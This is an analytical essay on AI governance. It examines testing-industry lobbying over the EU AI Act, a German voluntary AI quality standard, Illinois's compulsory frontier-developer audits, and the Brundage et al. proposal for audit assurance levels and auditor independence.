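In March 2026 a group of organisations wrote to German and European politicians to oppose moving high-risk products out of the AI Act. Their open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) ("No fragmentation of EU AI regulation"), says that lawmakers would then have to develop new AI safety requirements for one product law after another, with no guarantee that they would do so, or when. It points out that most existing laws, such as those on toys and pressure equipment, contain no specific requirements for AI. It says that even the rules on machinery and medical devices leave out risks such as poor data and lack of robustness.

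The first signatory was the TÜV-Verband, which says in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) that it represents the political interests of the TÜV testing companies. Its members sell conformity assessments, as does another signatory, DEKRA. The association's entry in the German lobbying register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), states that the association assesses the Omnibus from the point of view of assessment bodies and that simplification must not reduce consumer protection. TÜV Rheinland's entry (2026) repeats this description so closely that it names the association, rather than TÜV Rheinland, as the party making the demands.

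The objection may be right even though its backers would profit from it. AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaign on digital issues and do not sell product tests, signed the same letter. Legislators partly accepted the objection. They moved machinery but not medical devices or the other products, and ordered the Commission to fill the gap. The letter's prediction of more bureaucracy for companies is less convincing, because DIGITALEUROPE, which represents many of them, expects less.

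The TÜV-Verband welcomed the AI Act's longer deadlines, which also give its members time to obtain approval. In its June paper, it complains that national accreditation bodies are not ready in time for new laws, including the AI Act, and that certifiers and their clients lose business as a result. It proposes that certifiers be free to use an accreditor in another country, without asking permission, when their national one cannot yet offer a service.

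The paper says that the foreign accreditor would carry out a full assessment. The proposal would shorten queues but also introduce a little competition among accreditors. The paper acknowledges that European law generally has one accreditor per country because accreditation is a task in the public interest, not an ordinary service. If "not yet available" came to include "slower than abroad", certifiers could start choosing accreditors the way applicants now choose certifiers.

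### A German standard for AI that the Act mostly leaves alone

Most AI systems fall below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold and face few requirements under it. MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the German federal government, has developed a voluntary quality standard for these systems. Developers assess how much protection a particular use needs in areas such as reliability, transparency and fair treatment, then show that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The initiative hopes that a recognised sign of quality will build trust and help AI companies sell their products.

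Here the wish to speed adoption led to requirements where the law had almost none, which counts against the claim that promotion always lowers standards. But a voluntary standard must attract developers who could sell without it, and a chatbot maker will not spend six months proving the quality of a product that customers already buy. This creates pressure to make the standard easy to meet from the start, as the EPA did with its 33/50 programme. Its rigour will also depend on whether an independent assessor checks the developer's answers.

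### Compulsory audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state had required, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

When audits are compulsory, a developer that expects a bad report can't opt out. But making audits compulsory doesn't by itself make auditors independent, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

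There are also very few large frontier developers. Suppose six of them hire three audit firms, with two clients per firm. Losing one client would cost a firm half its income from this work, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier with 200 clients of similar size would lose half of one per cent. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the small number of clients could put these auditors under more pressure than most certifiers. But a handful of well-known audits will attract far more attention than thousands of routine certificates, so a bad one is more likely to be noticed.

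### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that AI cannot spread widely and lastingly unless people have good reason to trust it, and that independent experts with access to companies' private information must provide that reason. They warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". They want the number of auditors to grow rapidly "without compromising quality", a combination that the EPA's voluntary programmes and the BBBOnline seal failed to achieve.

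Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. They include AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an employee of the testing company UL Solutions. According to the paper, listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

Its most useful proposal for buyers is a set of four AI Assurance Levels. They indicate how much confidence an audit justifies, based on what the auditor could see and how much it had to take on trust.

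| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company as a whole, with more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
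| 3 | More of the company's systems and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At the lower levels, a determined company could still mislead its auditor, much as PIP did by hiding its industrial silicone before each visit. Brundage and his colleagues admit this, and buyers can see the risk from the level of the audit. Most certificates carry no such warning. A hospital group that knew one developer had a level 1 audit and another a level 2 could take the difference into account.

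The levels describe the depth of an audit, not its result, so a developer could do badly in a level 2 audit and still advertise the level while saying little about the findings. Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. There is good reason to restrict full reports, since they could help someone steal a model, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor's own account of how deeply it had looked.

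The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI. This would spread auditing faster, but if a tender accepted any frontier audit, developers would have a reason to seek the least demanding one. Specifying a minimum audit level in the tender would reduce that problem.

Other proposals deal with strictness more directly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measurements instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model. A developer could then lose a favourable conclusion within weeks of receiving it, which makes the audit less useful to anyone who wants a lasting credential to show customers. These proposals suggest that Brundage and colleagues have not let their interest in adoption lead them to ask for an easy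 test.

### Who should pay the auditors of frontier AI

Brundage and his colleagues see a risk in auditors being paid by the companies they audit, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms.

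Disclosure is probably the weakest of these measures, since Sah found that advisers sometimes became more biased after disclosing a conflict. Standard terms could do more if they required auditors to report when a developer cancels a contract halfway through, so that developers could still change auditors but not unnoticed.

The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It would be a non-profit body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. This is the best supported of the paper's safeguards, because studies of foreign auditors suggest that PCAOB inspections improved their work even though clients still paid them. The recent fall in PCAOB penalties shows that enforcement by such a body also depends on the government in power. A government eager for AI adoption could approve weak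 standards or appoint a lenient chair without changing who pays the auditors.

AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could also pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, according to the paper. Each would have its own interests, but having several funders would make the checkers less dependent on any one of them.

A more thorough reform would stop developers from choosing the auditors they pay for. Every frontier developer could pay a levy into a common fund, which a public body would use to appoint auditors, so no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work. Gujarat tested a similar arrangement and assigned auditors by lottery. A lottery works best when many auditors can do the job equally well, but few people can yet examine the inside of a frontier model, so the public body might have to choose from two or three firms or assemble a team from several.

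The levy would also shift power to whoever appoints the auditors. If a ministry with a target for AI adoption appointed them, auditors would no longer need to please developers, but they might want to please the ministry. A safety regulator, or a board that included representatives of people AI might harm, would have less reason to prefer favourable audits.
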